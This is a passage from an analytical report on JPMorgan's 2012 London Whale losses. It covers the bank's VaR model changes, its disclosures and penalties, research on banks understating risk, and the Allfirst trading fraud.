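Cont and Wagalath (2015) developed that model in *Risk management for whales*. It combines ordinary market movements with the effect of the holder's own sales to give a liquidation-adjusted VaR. The modeller has to specify how quickly the bank would sell and how far its sales would move prices. The adjustment adds little for a small holding in a busy market, but Cont and Wagalath found that it made a substantial difference for large, concentrated positions.

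They applied it to the London Whale by assuming that JPMorgan would close investment-grade index positions with a notional of $278 billion over five months. *Living wills and LVAR could help kill liquidity risk* reports a result of more than $10.5 billion. The $278 billion is larger than the SCP's net $157 billion, presumably because it doesn't subtract positions on the other side. To finish in five months, the bank would have had to trade about $2.6 billion a day, more than the $1.9 billion a day by which the portfolio had grown in the first quarter.

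The $10.5 billion is an estimate of a bad outcome, so an actual loss of $6.2 billion doesn't contradict it. The estimate depends on how deep the market is, which is hard to know before a large sale. JPMorgan could also have reduced the cost by selling more slowly or by finding buyers for whole blocks of the portfolio. But even a rough calculation of this kind would have given a loss in the billions. The bank's reported daily VaR was in the tens or hundreds of millions under both models, because neither included the cost of selling.

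## The return to the old model, the disclosures and the penalties

JPMorgan dropped the new VaR model in early May 2012, before anyone had found the division error it later became known for. The April losses prompted a member of the Model Review Group to look again at West End, an unapproved set of pricing tools used in part of the calculation. West End could estimate hazard rates and correlations in two ways. The reviewers had approved the Gaussian copula, then the industry's standard formula for how defaults cluster, but West End used a method Hagan had written unless someone changed the setting. According to the task force, the wrong setting hardly affected the VaR, but it drew attention to the rest of the model, which the bank then decided to stop using.

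Metrick attributes the reversal to the discovery that the bank had not implemented the model properly. This is generally right, but the worst mistake can't have been what prompted the reversal.

JPMorgan also had to choose a VaR to publish by 10 May, because a large American company must file its Form 10-Q within 40 days of the end of a quarter. Repairing the new model in that time would have been risky, and investors had already seen a year of figures from the old one. But the return to the old model didn't show that it was accurate, and by the spring its figures were probably too low as well.

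### The April and May filings

JPMorgan announced its first-quarter results on 13 April in a Form 8-K, which companies use to report news between their regular filings. The bank put the CIO's average VaR for the quarter at $67 million and did not mention a new model. In its 10-Q of 10 May, it put the same average at $129 million. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* pointed out that even the footnote describing the CIO's VaR was the same in both filings.

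An investor would probably have compared these figures with those for 2011 in the bank's annual report, which all came from the old model.

| Comparison | VaR published 13 April ($67 million) | VaR published 10 May ($129 million) |
|---|---|---|
| With the 2011 average ($57 million) | 18% higher | 126% higher |
| With the highest day of 2011 ($80 million) | 16% lower | 61% higher |

In April, the published VaR suggested that the CIO was taking slightly more risk than usual. On 13 April, a week after the press reported on Iksil's huge positions, Dimon told analysts that the fuss was a "tempest in a teapot". Investors had few figures besides the VaR with which to check this reassurance, and the VaR supported it. The $129 million figure would have contradicted it, because it put the CIO's average daily risk in the first quarter above its highest daily risk in 2011.

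A quarterly average also hides growth within the quarter. Before JPMorgan announced its results, the CIO's VaR under the old model had more than doubled, from $77 million at the end of 2011 to $187 million at the end of March, according to *The JP Morgan Surprise* (2012), an analysis by MSCI, which sells risk models.

Neither figure would have led an investor to expect a $2 billion loss in the next few weeks, but the old model's figures would at least have shown that the CIO's risk was growing fast.

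### What Dimon said

On a conference call on 10 May, Dimon called the strategy "flawed, complex, poorly reviewed, poorly executed and poorly monitored", according to headlines collected in *JPM* (2012), on the finance blog Calculated Risk. He also disclosed the model change. Gulf News later reported in *JPMorgan deploys new trading model* that the bank had reviewed the new VaR model, found it "inadequate" and gone back to the previous one.

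Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012) noted at the time that he did not explain why the bank had adopted the model. When an analyst asked about the change, he answered that the bank constantly updates its models to improve them. This was true, but it made the change sound routine. He left out that the CIO had exceeded its VaR limit in January, that its staff had said the new model would fix the breach, and that he had approved a higher firmwide limit while the bank waited for the model. The bank acknowledged the connection between the breach and the new model two months later.

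Dimon was franker in June, when he conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that the new model had let the CIO take more risk. But Treasury & Risk's *Dimon Grilled on Risk Model* (2012) also quotes him as saying that on 13 April the bank was "still unaware that the model might have contributed to the problem".

That claim is plausible, since the reviewers didn't re-examine the model until May. But it explains only why the bank didn't disclose that the model was faulty. Senior managers had known since January that a new model was coming and would lower the CIO's VaR. The bank could have told investors that the $67 million came from a different model without knowing that the model contained mistakes.

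### Whether JPMorgan had to disclose the change

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates what American companies tell their investors. Item 305 of its Regulation S-K requires large companies to quantify their market risk and allows them to use VaR. If a company changes its model's key characteristics, assumptions or parameters and the effect is material (important to a reasonable investor), it must explain why. It must also make the figures comparable, either by recalculating the previous year's figures with the new method or by also reporting both years' figures under the old one. In quarterly reports, a company must discuss material changes in its market risk since the end of the previous year.

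Either comparison would have shown that the model change halved the reported risk. The first would have shown much lower figures for 2011, and the second would have put the old model's $129 million next to the new model's $67 million.

Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, said within weeks of the announcement that companies are supposed to disclose changes to a VaR model's characteristics, Treasury & Risk reported. Harvey Pitt, a former SEC chairman, expected the agency to examine the disclosures and the reasons for the new model, according to Arab News' *JPMorgan to be haunted by change in risk model*. In August, the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* (2012) still listed the adequacy of the VaR disclosure among the concerns about the affair.

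In a letter of 25 July, the SEC's staff asked JPMorgan how many VaR models it used, how it combined their results, how it validated changes and whether it ran old and new models in parallel before switching (SEC, 2012). They also asked how the bank decided when Item 305 required it to disclose a change. JPMorgan replied in August, and the staff sent more questions in November.

Douglas Braunstein, the bank's chief financial officer, replied in a letter on 3 December that the bank had made an "interim change" to the model in the first quarter but had reversed it before filing the 10-Q. The bank therefore believed there was "no model change within the meaning of" the rules. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, reproduced the Bloomberg report on the letter in *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*.

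This argument is stronger than it sounds, because Item 305 applies to annual and quarterly reports, and JPMorgan used the old model in both its annual report for 2011 and its 10-Q for the first quarter. An investor who read only those two documents could compare $57 million with $129 million and see correctly that the CIO's risk had risen sharply. The comparability rule is meant to stop a change of method from hiding a change in risk, and the 10-Q did not hide the increase.

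JPMorgan Chase could have complied with Item 305 and still misled investors in its 13 April announcement, because securities law prohibits misleading statements about important facts wherever a company makes them. The bank had also declared that the exhibits to its 8-K, including the results supplement, counted as "filed", which exposed it to more liability than if it had only "furnished" them, as companies often do. The Senate investigators counted the failure to disclose the model change among the ways the bank had misinformed investors.

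The bank's reading would also create an odd incentive. A company could adopt a model that halves its VaR, use it for its risk limits for three months, announce the lower figure with its earnings and then switch back just before filing the 10-Q, all without having to report a model change. Nobody has shown that JPMorgan planned this, and the reversal embarrassed the bank badly. But the bank could argue that the change was interim only because its reviewers re-examined West End in early May and found the model flawed. Otherwise, it would presumably have published the $67 million figure in the 10-Q too.

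The SEC never ruled on whether the bank's reading of Item 305 was correct. Its staff sent a last set of questions in February 2013 and closed the review on 27 February without ruling out later action, according to Fox Business' *JPMorgan risk disclosures fell short for regulators*. The staff did get more detail about models in the bank's later reports. Shareholders had begun suing within a week of the May announcement, and in 2015 JPMorgan settled their class action for $150 million, which also left the question undecided.

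### The third and fourth models

JPMorgan used the old model for less than two months after bringing it back. On 2 July 2012 the bank moved most of the SCP to its investment bank, and during the third quarter it began using a third model for the whole portfolio, including the part that stayed with the CIO. The third model lowered the bank's average total VaR for the quarter by $36 million, or 24%, to $115 million.

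This time the bank explained the difference, after the SEC's staff asked it to. In a letter of 20 February, JPMorgan Chase (2013) wrote that the third model used the credit indices' own price histories. The previous model had constructed those histories from the spreads of the individual companies in an index and the "basis", the gap between the index and its companies.

Using the index's own prices is a sensible choice for a portfolio that consists largely of index contracts, and it could legitimately lower VaR by a lot. If the company quotes and the basis come from different sources or different times of day, the constructed history contains small errors. Suppose that these errors have a standard deviation of 1 basis point and are independent for each index. In the two-index book used earlier, where each spread has a standard deviation of 4 basis points, they add only 3% to the VaR of either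 position on its own:

√(4² + 1²) / 4 = 1.03

The errors affect the hedged book much more. With a correlation of 0.9, they raise its variance from 12.8 to 20.8 and its VaR from $5.9 million to $7.5 million. Removing them would cut the VaR by 22%. This is close to the bank's 24% only by coincidence, since the numbers in this example are invented and the bank's figure covers all its trading. But correcting such errors can plausibly account for a large fall in VaR.

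The third model therefore gives some belated support to Hagan's claim that the old model was too conservative. It is the only public evidence for the claim that doesn't come from the CIO or depend on a count of exceptions. The support is limited because the bank was again judging its own model. When the SEC's staff asked how the bank had validated the model, the bank replied that its Model Review Group had approved it before use, but it redacted part of its answer from the public version of the letter.

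The third model lowered average total VaR by $22 million over the last six months of 2012. If it lowered the third-quarter average by $36 million, the reduction must have fallen to about $8 million in the fourth quarter, probably because the bank was shrinking the portfolio.

American Banker's *JPMorgan Changes VaR Model Again But It's Still a Black Box* criticized the bank for not recalculating earlier periods, which it said made it impossible to compare the models over time. This is fair but somewhat overstated, because anyone could add the $36 million back to the $115 million and compare the total, $151 million, with earlier quarters. The April 2012 announcement did not include a figure that would have let readers make a similar adjustment.

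By April 2013, JPMorgan had switched to a fourth model "to achieve consistency with like products" in its investment bank, according to the Bloomberg report in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013). JPMorgan called the effect on the investment bank's VaR "insignificant".

The Senate investigators saw a pattern of model changes that lowered the bank's reported risk, based on two cases, the new model of January 2012 and the third model. They published their report a month before news of the fourth model. Of the four switches up to April 2013, two lowered VaR substantially, one raised it and one made little difference. That is weak evidence of a habit, especially since the two reductions happened under different managers and in different circumstances. The fourth switch fits the bank's explanation well, because a bank that wanted lower figures would gain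 almost nothing from it. Measuring the SCP's contracts in the same way as similar ones elsewhere in the bank also made it harder to give one portfolio a convenient model of its own.

JPMorgan later changed how it tested VaR, too. American Banker's *JPMorgan Revises Market Risk Gauge to Show Trading Losses* reported that for 2013 the bank replaced daily results that included its fees with a measure that incorporated new regulatory requirements. The bank had no losing days in 2013 on the old measure, but on the new one it made money on only 177 of 260 days and its losses exceeded VaR twice.

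These figures confirm that a year without exceptions, which Hagan used as an argument against the old model, can result from how a bank counts its results. Even two exceptions, though they look too few, would not be unusual for a bank that makes money on 68% of days, because some income still cushions its losses. If results follow a normal distribution, zero is 0.47 standard deviations below the average. An exception then requires a result 1.645 + 0.47, or about 2.1, standard deviations below the average, which should happen on only four to five days a year.

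### What the regulators punished

Five agencies fined JPMorgan a total of about $1.02 billion in 2013, roughly a sixth of the loss. Only the OCC's case covered how the bank managed its models.

| Agency | Fine ($ million) | Main grounds | Role of the VaR change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | 300 | Weak oversight, risk management, valuation controls, models and audit | Part of the findings on models |
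| Federal Reserve | 200 | Weak oversight; failure to report known weaknesses | Indirect at most |
| SEC | 200 | Misstated results; weak controls over valuations | None |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority | 220 | Weak controls, poor market conduct and lack of openness | Not a breach in itself |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | 100 | Reckless trading on one day | None |

The OCC examined the bank's model controls after the losses. In a supervisory letter that Senate investigators later made public, it called the management of the CIO's VaR model an "unsafe and unsound banking practice". The phrase is a legal term. A US regulator that finds such a practice can penalize the bank and order it to stop, even if the bank has broken no specific rule.

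The OCC (2013) issued a cease-and-desist order on 14 January, to which JPMorgan consented. It found violations of law or regulation and unsafe practices, and listed inadequate control of market-risk models among the deficiencies. In September the OCC (2013) added the $300 million penalty, again citing failures in developing and implementing models. It was punishing the bank for approving and running a model badly, and did not find that the bank had designed the model to deceive, a much more serious charge that would have been harder to prove.

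The Federal Reserve supervises the parent company, and the OCC supervises its bank subsidiary. According to the Federal Reserve's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. to pay $200 million* (2013), managers had found deficiencies in the risk-management systems but failed to properly inform the board of directors and the Fed. The violation was this failure to inform them, though the VaR model may have been among the deficiencies.

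The SEC's case is the easiest to confuse with the VaR affair, because JPMorgan restated two first-quarter figures in 2012, its VaR in May and its earnings in July. The July restatement cut net income for the quarter by $459 million because the traders had valued the SCP too favourably (JPMorgan Chase, 2012). The charges in the SEC's *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (2013) concern this second restatement. The SEC charged the bank with misreporting its results and lacking controls that would have caught the traders' valuations.

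JPMorgan told the SEC in July 2012 that the CIO's VaR model used independent prices for most of the SCP's positions and the traders' prices for only a few. Correcting the valuations would therefore have changed the VaR very little, and correcting the VaR model would not have changed the earnings. It seems odd that the bank used independent prices for its risk model but relied on the traders' prices for its accounts, and the SEC's staff asked it to explain why.

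The SEC required the bank to admit wrongdoing, which was unusual at the time. Gandel (2013), in *Did the SEC let JPMorgan off the hook?*, criticized the admission because JPMorgan said it had broken a law but wouldn't say which one. For the VaR disclosure, the charges matter more than the wording of the admission. The SEC had questioned the bank about Item 305 for seven months, but it brought a case about a loss hidden by false valuations. Perhaps its lawyers found the bank's argument on Item 305 hard to beat, or perhaps the valuation case was stronger.

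The Financial Conduct Authority's share was $220 million, according to Newser's *JPMorgan Will Pay $920M in London Whale Fines* (2013). The British regulator fined the bank for breaching its general principles, which require firms to act with skill and care, control their affairs, observe proper standards of market conduct and be open with the regulator. These principles are broad enough to cover a badly run risk model without a separate charge.

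The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most American swaps trading, was still investigating when those four agencies settled in September, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $920 Million for London Whale Loss*. It issued its order in October, finding that the traders had acted recklessly on 29 February 2012, when they sold more than $7 billion of protection on one index, $4.6 billion of it within three hours. The bank valued the portfolio at month-end prices, so a lower spread that day meant a smaller reported loss.

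This could have been worthwhile because selling $7 billion of protection would have added roughly $70 million to the value of a $100 billion position. That estimate assumes, as in the earlier example, that each $1 billion of trading moves the spread by 0.2 basis points, so the sale would narrow it by 1.4 basis points, and that each $1 billion of the position gains or loses $500,000 per basis point. The new VaR model may have made such trades easier, since without it the CIO would have been over its limit that day, but the CFTC's case didn't depend on that.

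### The cases against individuals

JPMorgan first took back pay from the CIO managers responsible for the portfolio. In August 2013 American prosecutors charged Martin-Artajo and Julien Grout, a junior trader who recorded the SCP's daily valuations, with hiding losses by overvaluing the positions. The SEC filed civil fraud charges against both men. Canellos (2013) said in *Statement on SEC Enforcement Action Against JPMorgan* that they had exploited "massive shortcomings" in the bank's controls. Iksil agreed to cooperate in return for not being prosecuted. No authority brought a case against Hagan, or against anyone else over the VaR model.

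The criminal case never went to trial. Martin-Artajo was in Spain, where a court refused to extradite him in 2015, and Grout was in France, which doesn't extradite its own citizens to the United States. In July 2017 prosecutors dropped the charges against both, saying they could no longer rely on Iksil's testimony because of his recent statements and writings about the affair. The SEC dropped its civil case the next month.

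Britain's Financial Conduct Authority ended its investigation of Iksil in 2015 without taking action. In February 2016 it fined Macris, who had run the CIO's international office, £792,900 for failing to be open with the regulator about the portfolio's troubles in the spring of 2012.

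## Evidence from other banks

Few changes to a risk model are as well documented as JPMorgan's. At most banks, outsiders can see only the published VaR, the number of exceptions and sometimes a chart of daily results. Researchers have used these figures, and confidential ones from regulators, to test whether banks understate their risk, and the early studies found that banks overstated it.

### VaR that was too high

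*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) studied the daily results and one-day 99% VaRs of six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Losses should exceed an accurate 99% VaR on one day in 100, or about 36 of the 3,640 days studied. They exceeded the banks' VaRs on 16 days. At four of the six banks, the average VaR was between 1.6 and more than 3 times the loss exceeded on only 1% of days.

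The banks were less safe than this suggests. Fourteen of the 16 exceptions, some of them huge, came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the banks' models with a simple one that forecast volatility from each bank's past profits and losses and ignored its positions. The simple model gave lower VaRs on average, but its exceptions were no worse in total because it reacted faster when markets became turbulent.

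Canadian banks seem to have overstated their VaR even more. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) uses daily figures from the annual reports of the six largest Canadian banks. Their losses exceeded VaR on two of 7,354 trading days, compared with the 74 or so expected from an accurate 99% VaR.

Banks often test VaR against daily results that include fees, which partly explains why they had so few exceptions. The same problem undermined Hagan's argument about the year without exceptions. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average daily profit from its results, the average exception rate rose to about 1%, although the three most cautious banks still had very few.

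Fees alone could explain why the Canadian banks had only two exceptions in 7,354 days. By the estimate given earlier, JPMorgan's average daily result in 2011 was 1.26 standard deviations above zero. A bank with that cushion and a perfectly accurate 99% VaR has an exception only when its result is more than 3.59 standard deviations below average (2.33 + 1.26). Under a normal distribution, this happens about once in 6,000 days. The Canadian banks may have had a smaller cushion, but their low number of exceptions doesn't by itself prove that their VaR was too high.

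Fees can also hide a VaR that is too low. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models against results that included fees and profits from intraday trades, and that this could lead them to accept faulty models. At the six US banks, the average daily profit was about 0.6 standard deviations. Suppose a bank with that average reports a VaR 20% below the correct figure. If it tests the VaR against price changes alone, it will have about eight exceptions in a 250-day year, compared with the 2.5 expected from an accurate model. If it includes the fees, it will have about 1.8, and its model will look slightly too cautious.

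Banks also had reasons to prefer a high VaR. Regulators penalised too many exceptions but never too few. Some banks added up the VaRs of separate groups of positions without allowing for diversification, as the rules required in certain cases. Berkowitz and O'Brien noticed that the banks with the highest VaRs had less modelling experience, so these banks may have been leaving room for mistakes.

### The same banks in a crisis

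O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, followed five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Before June 2007, the banks' VaRs were roughly twice as high as they needed to be, and exceptions were very rare. Afterward, losses exceeded the 99% VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three of the banks, and on 5% and 10% at the other two.

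Over the whole period, four of the five banks' exception rates were statistically consistent with 1%. A bank can therefore pass a test of its average exception rate even if its VaR is far too high for years and then far too low.

The way the banks calculated VaR can explain most of this reversal without any assumption about motive. They used one to five years of past prices, so their figures rose slowly when markets became turbulent. If volatility doubles before a model adjusts, losses will exceed a previously accurate 99% VaR on about 12% of days. But market turbulence makes it harder to explain the differences between the five banks, since they all faced the same crisis. Three more than doubled their average VaR, while the other two raised theirs very slowly despite continuing losses.

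Canadian banks' record changed too. In a student research paper, *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, Chen and Zheng (2010) counted 47 exceptions at five banks during the crisis, against an expected 43. The widest survey, *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), uses figures from the filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. The table converts the counts to a common scale, on which an accurate 99% VaR would score 10.

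| Banks | Period | Exceptions per 1,000 trading days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 US | 1998–2000 | 4.4 | Berkowitz and O'Brien |
| 6 Canadian | 1999–2005 | 0.3 | Pérignon and colleagues |
| 16 US, Canadian and European | 2002–2006 | 1.4 | Begley and colleagues |
| The same 16 | 2007–2009 | 24 | Begley and colleagues |
| 5 US | From June 2007 | 27 to 100 | O'Brien and Szerszen |
| 5 Canadian | Financial crisis | 11 | Chen and Zheng |
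| The same 16 | 2010–2013 | 2.4 | Begley and colleagues |

The studies that found VaR too high mostly covered different markets from those that found it too low. The pattern continued in the second quarter of 2025, when new US tariffs unsettled markets and US banks had more exceptions than in any quarter since 2021, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty*.

JPMorgan changed its model at a time when exceptions were rare across the industry. Hagan's belief that the old VaR was too conservative was therefore an ordinary one for a modeller in 2012, even if his evidence was weak.

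### Exceptions and a shortage of capital

Begley and colleagues used exceptions to test whether banks understate VaR when they are short of capital. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but it shouldn't have more exceptions, because an accurate 99% VaR has the same exception rate whatever the bank holds. If exceptions become more frequent after a bank's capital falls, its VaR has probably become too low.

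"The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk" compares each bank's equity, as a share of its assets, at the start of a quarter with the number of exceptions (days when losses exceeded VaR) during that quarter. It measures each bank against its own average, to allow for lasting differences between banks, and removes the effect of anything that hit all the banks at once. A one-standard-deviation fall in the equity ratio was associated with 1.17 more exceptions in the quarter, when an accurate model should produce about 0.63 in total.

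Adding the two gives 1.8 exceptions in 63 trading days, or 2.9% of days. Under a normal distribution, that implies VaR was about 18% too low, close to the paper's estimate of 20%. But a one-standard-deviation fall in equity is large. For a typical bank in the sample, equity would drop from about 5.6% of assets to 3.4%, so most banks would have understated VaR by much less.

One objection is that a crisis can both reduce a bank's capital and make its model inaccurate, even if the bank isn't trying to save capital. A bank with many mortgage securities might lose money, see its equity fall and keep having exceptions because its model still relies on data from calm years.

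Begley and colleagues used the regulatory penalties for exceptions to separate the two explanations. The capital requirement for trading is VaR multiplied by a number that starts at 3 and stays there for up to four exceptions in a year. The fifth exception raises the multiplier to 3.4 and brings closer scrutiny, and the multiplier reaches 4 at ten exceptions. A bank with two or three exceptions in the past nine months therefore has a good reason not to understate its VaR, while a bank that already has four or five will probably face the scrutiny anyway and so loses less by understating it.

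Banks with four to eight exceptions over three quarters averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, while banks with three or fewer averaged 0.28. Exceptions cluster, so some difference was likely whatever the banks' motives. But Begley and colleagues argue that a model's quality shouldn't change suddenly at four exceptions, and they found no meaningful effect when they moved the dividing line. The test is clever but has little data, since only 24 of its 445 observations are in the group just above the line.

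A more serious limit is that the main result comes from the crisis. Without the period from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the relation between a bank's equity and its exceptions was statistically indistinguishable from zero after controlling for differences between banks and quarters. The study gives good evidence that, during the crisis, banks short of capital reported VaRs that were too low, and some evidence that they did so to save capital. It gives little reason to think that banks habitually did this in calmer years like 2012.

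JPMorgan is in the main sample for 32 quarters and averages 0.38 exceptions per quarter, fewer than an accurate model should have. The sample covers only 99% VaRs, so it excludes the London Whale episode, by which time JPMorgan was publishing a 95% VaR. The study's wider sample adds 95% VaRs, but it could not have included the new model because it draws on quarterly and annual filings. JPMorgan used the new model internally for three months and then dropped it, and its 10-Q for the first quarter of 2012 used the old one.

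### Several estimates for one borrower

Exceptions are hard to compare across banks because banks hold different positions. Syndicated loans allow a cleaner comparison because several banks lend to the same company. Under the Basel II rules, large banks can use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower will default, and a lower estimate reduces the capital they must hold. The company's chance of defaulting is the same for every bank in the syndicate, so any difference in their estimates must come from their models or judgment.

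In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) used confidential US data on loans of at least $20 million. They measured how far each bank's default estimate was from the median for the same loan in the same quarter. The data covered 14,870 loans for which 15 banks reported estimates from 2010 to 2013. The lowest bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and the highest bank's averaged 69% above it.

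Banks with less capital tended to estimate lower default probabilities. A bank's estimate was on average 0.07 percentage points lower for each percentage point its Tier 1 ratio (core capital divided by risk-weighted assets) was lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap in estimates between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point. Reducing a default estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% cuts the risk weight of a typical loan from about 90% to 75%, which lowers the required capital by a sixth.

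In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low default estimates remained when they compared each bank with itself over time. They made this comparison to test whether the link arose because banks that are relaxed about risk hold less capital and also sincerely expect fewer defaults. The link was stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for loans to private companies, where outsiders have less information with which to challenge the bank.

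The comparison shows which bank's estimate is lower, but not which is right. The median is also an unreliable benchmark, because only two banks reported on a typical loan in the data. If one estimates 1% and the other 2%, the median is 1.5%, and the first looks too low even if the second is too cautious.

Plosser and Santos point out that banks divide their capital among departments, so a department can have a reason to understate risk even when the bank as a whole has enough capital. This fits the CIO, which was under orders to cut its risk-weighted assets.

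Regulators have applied the same idea to trading. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international capital standards, published an exercise in which banks measured the risk of identical trading portfolios. Begley and colleagues cite its analysis to show that assumptions about volatility and correlation can change VaR significantly. Because the portfolios are identical, differences in positions can't explain differences in the results. But the portfolios are also hypothetical, so a bank saves no capital by understating their risk. Such an exercise is therefore better at measuring honest disagreement than at detecting manipulation.

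*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examines the introduction of the new rules in Germany, using data on individual loans. Unlike the syndicated loan data, these data show which borrowers defaulted. German banks moved their loans to the model-based approach in stages, so for a time some loans were under the banks' own models while others were still under standard risk weights. Behn and colleagues found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more where they had more to gain.

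According to a working-paper version of *The limits of model-based regulation*, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models predicted. Loans made under the model-based approach also defaulted more often than other loans, despite carrying lower risk weights. A recession could explain the low predictions, since it makes almost any forecast look optimistic, but it doesn't explain why the supposedly safer loans did worse. Banks charged higher interest rates on these loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew the loans were riskier than the capital models implied.

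*Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), a review of this research, concludes that large banks often used their discretion over models to reduce their capital requirements. The loan studies support this better than the VaR studies do, but estimating a company's default risk is very different from calculating VaR for a book of credit derivatives. The evidence makes a capital motive at JPMorgan more believable, but it does not show that this motive led to the new VaR model, which was to provide only a small part of the savings in Martin-Artajo's plan.

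### False inputs at Allfirst

In February 2002 Allied Irish Banks announced that it was investigating a suspected fraud at Allfirst, its subsidiary in Baltimore. John Rusnak, a currency trader there, had lost $691 million and hidden the losses with trades that didn't exist.

*Rusnak's fraudulent trading strategy revealed*, a Risk.net article, explains how Rusnak entered fake options in pairs. In each pair, he pretended to sell an expensive option on the yen and buy a similar one at the same strike price (the exchange rate at which the holder can trade). The two prices cancelled out, so no cash had to change hands. The option he had supposedly sold expired the same day and disappeared from the books. The one he had supposedly bought lasted for weeks and appeared as a valuable asset, which hid a real loss.

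Calling the supposed counterparties would have exposed the fake options. But they were in Asia, and Rusnak persuaded the staff responsible for confirming trades that offsetting pairs didn't need to be confirmed. Promontory Financial Group's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002), which resulted from the independent inquiry, lists this among the main control failures.

Rusnak also had to keep his VaR within its limit. The fake options helped because they appeared to offset real positions. He also reported false "holdover" trades, supposedly made too late in the day for the bank's system to include. Allfirst's risk staff took the list of these trades from Rusnak's own computer and fed it into the VaR calculation. According to The Irish Times' *Lack of controls gave Rusnak free rein*, he sometimes left the same holdover position on the list for three days in a row. Nobody noticed,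 although a real holdover trade should have entered the system and left the list by the next day.

False holdovers can reduce VaR by almost any amount. Suppose a trader owns $100 million of yen and the exchange rate has a daily standard deviation of 0.7%. The 95% VaR is 1.645 × $0.7 million, or $1.15 million. If he reports a false sale of $80 million, the model includes only the remaining $20 million, and the VaR falls to $230,000.

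The exchange rates that Allfirst used to check Rusnak's positions were also unreliable. WatersTechnology's *Allfirst's Rusnak Manipulated Reuters Data* reports that he supplied the rates and had manipulated them. They came from a Reuters terminal but passed through his computer before reaching the database that the rest of the bank used. *Yet Another Scandal*, a New York University teaching case by Nahata and Stauber, lists his spreadsheet among the tools he used to corrupt the VaR.

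Rusnak's scheme depended on nobody checking his trades or rates. JPMorgan's positions were real, and staff, reviewers and top executives all knew about the new model before the bank adopted it.

Both banks nevertheless let the people whose risk they were measuring take part in the calculation. Rusnak supplied data for his own VaR, and Hagan, who worked for the traders, built and ran the CIO's model. Both calculations depended on spreadsheets that no independent reviewer had checked from beginning to end.

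The low VaR also kept senior managers from looking closely in both cases. The Irish Times' *Cronin was 'key weak link' in control process* lists the small expected profits and risk limits of Allfirst's currency operation among the reasons executives in Baltimore and Dublin paid it little attention. At JPMorgan, the new model ended the breach notices that had been reaching top executives.

### Evidence of intent

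The Allfirst records are enough to show that Rusnak meant to deceive, because nobody enters a nonexistent option by mistake. A low VaR is much weaker evidence of intent because honest modellers can also produce one. Danielsson, James and colleagues found in *Model risk of risk models* that different risk models give similar results in calm markets but diverge in distressed ones. The best statistical evidence of understated VaR comes from a crisis, when honest errors were also largest.

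A bank can also end up with a biased model even if every modeller is honest. Suppose modellers propose ten defensible changes over several years, five of which would each raise VaR by 10% and five of which would each lower it by 10%. Adopting all ten would lower VaR by 5%. But if managers adopt all five that lower VaR and only two that raise it, perhaps because they ask harder questions about unwelcome results, VaR falls by 29%. The bank's filings would then show too many exceptions and lower capital requirements, even though no one had submitted a false number.

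Data come closest to showing intent when they include a second estimate that the bank used itself. In the loan studies, interest rates serve as that estimate, because a bank that believed its own low default estimate would not charge the borrower extra. Plosser and Santos found that the default estimates of banks with little capital explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged. Those banks apparently set rates using information that they left out of the estimates they gave to regulators. This suggests intent, but the finding rests on only eight banks, and different departments may have produced the two figures without consulting each other.

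VaR has no equivalent of the interest rate. JPMorgan published two very different average VaRs for the CIO for the same quarter, but from those figures alone a researcher could tell only that the bank had changed its method, not that the CIO was over its limit when it adopted the new model. The evidence for that came from internal emails and the bank's own inquiry, which outsiders would probably never have seen if the portfolio had made money.

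## Controls on changes to risk models

In April 2011, nine months before JPMorgan switched models in January 2012, US regulators advised banks on how to handle such changes. The guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is usually known as SR 11-7. It covers independent review, side-by-side tests of old and new models, and the dangers of spreadsheets. JPMorgan had some of the controls that could have stopped the change and lacked others. A few of these controls would have come too late even if they had worked perfectly.

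### Independent validation

In a validation, people who neither built a model nor use it check whether it works. According to SR 11-7, these reviewers need an incentive to be critical, the skill to find faults and enough influence to get them fixed. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model until it has resolved them, or should use it only under very tight constraints.

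JPMorgan's Model Review Group placed no such constraints on the new model and did not check the spreadsheets closely enough to find the division error.

The reviewers also lacked the influence to stop the bank from using models they had not approved. After the losses, OCC examiners found that the bank was using 40 VaR models that the reviewers had rejected. The CIO had used another VaR model, for regulatory capital, for several years without their approval, because the developers had not supplied the documents they asked for. The reviewers never took the problem to senior management. These findings appear in *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, misdated 2012), a May 2013 letter to the regulators from Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate investigation.

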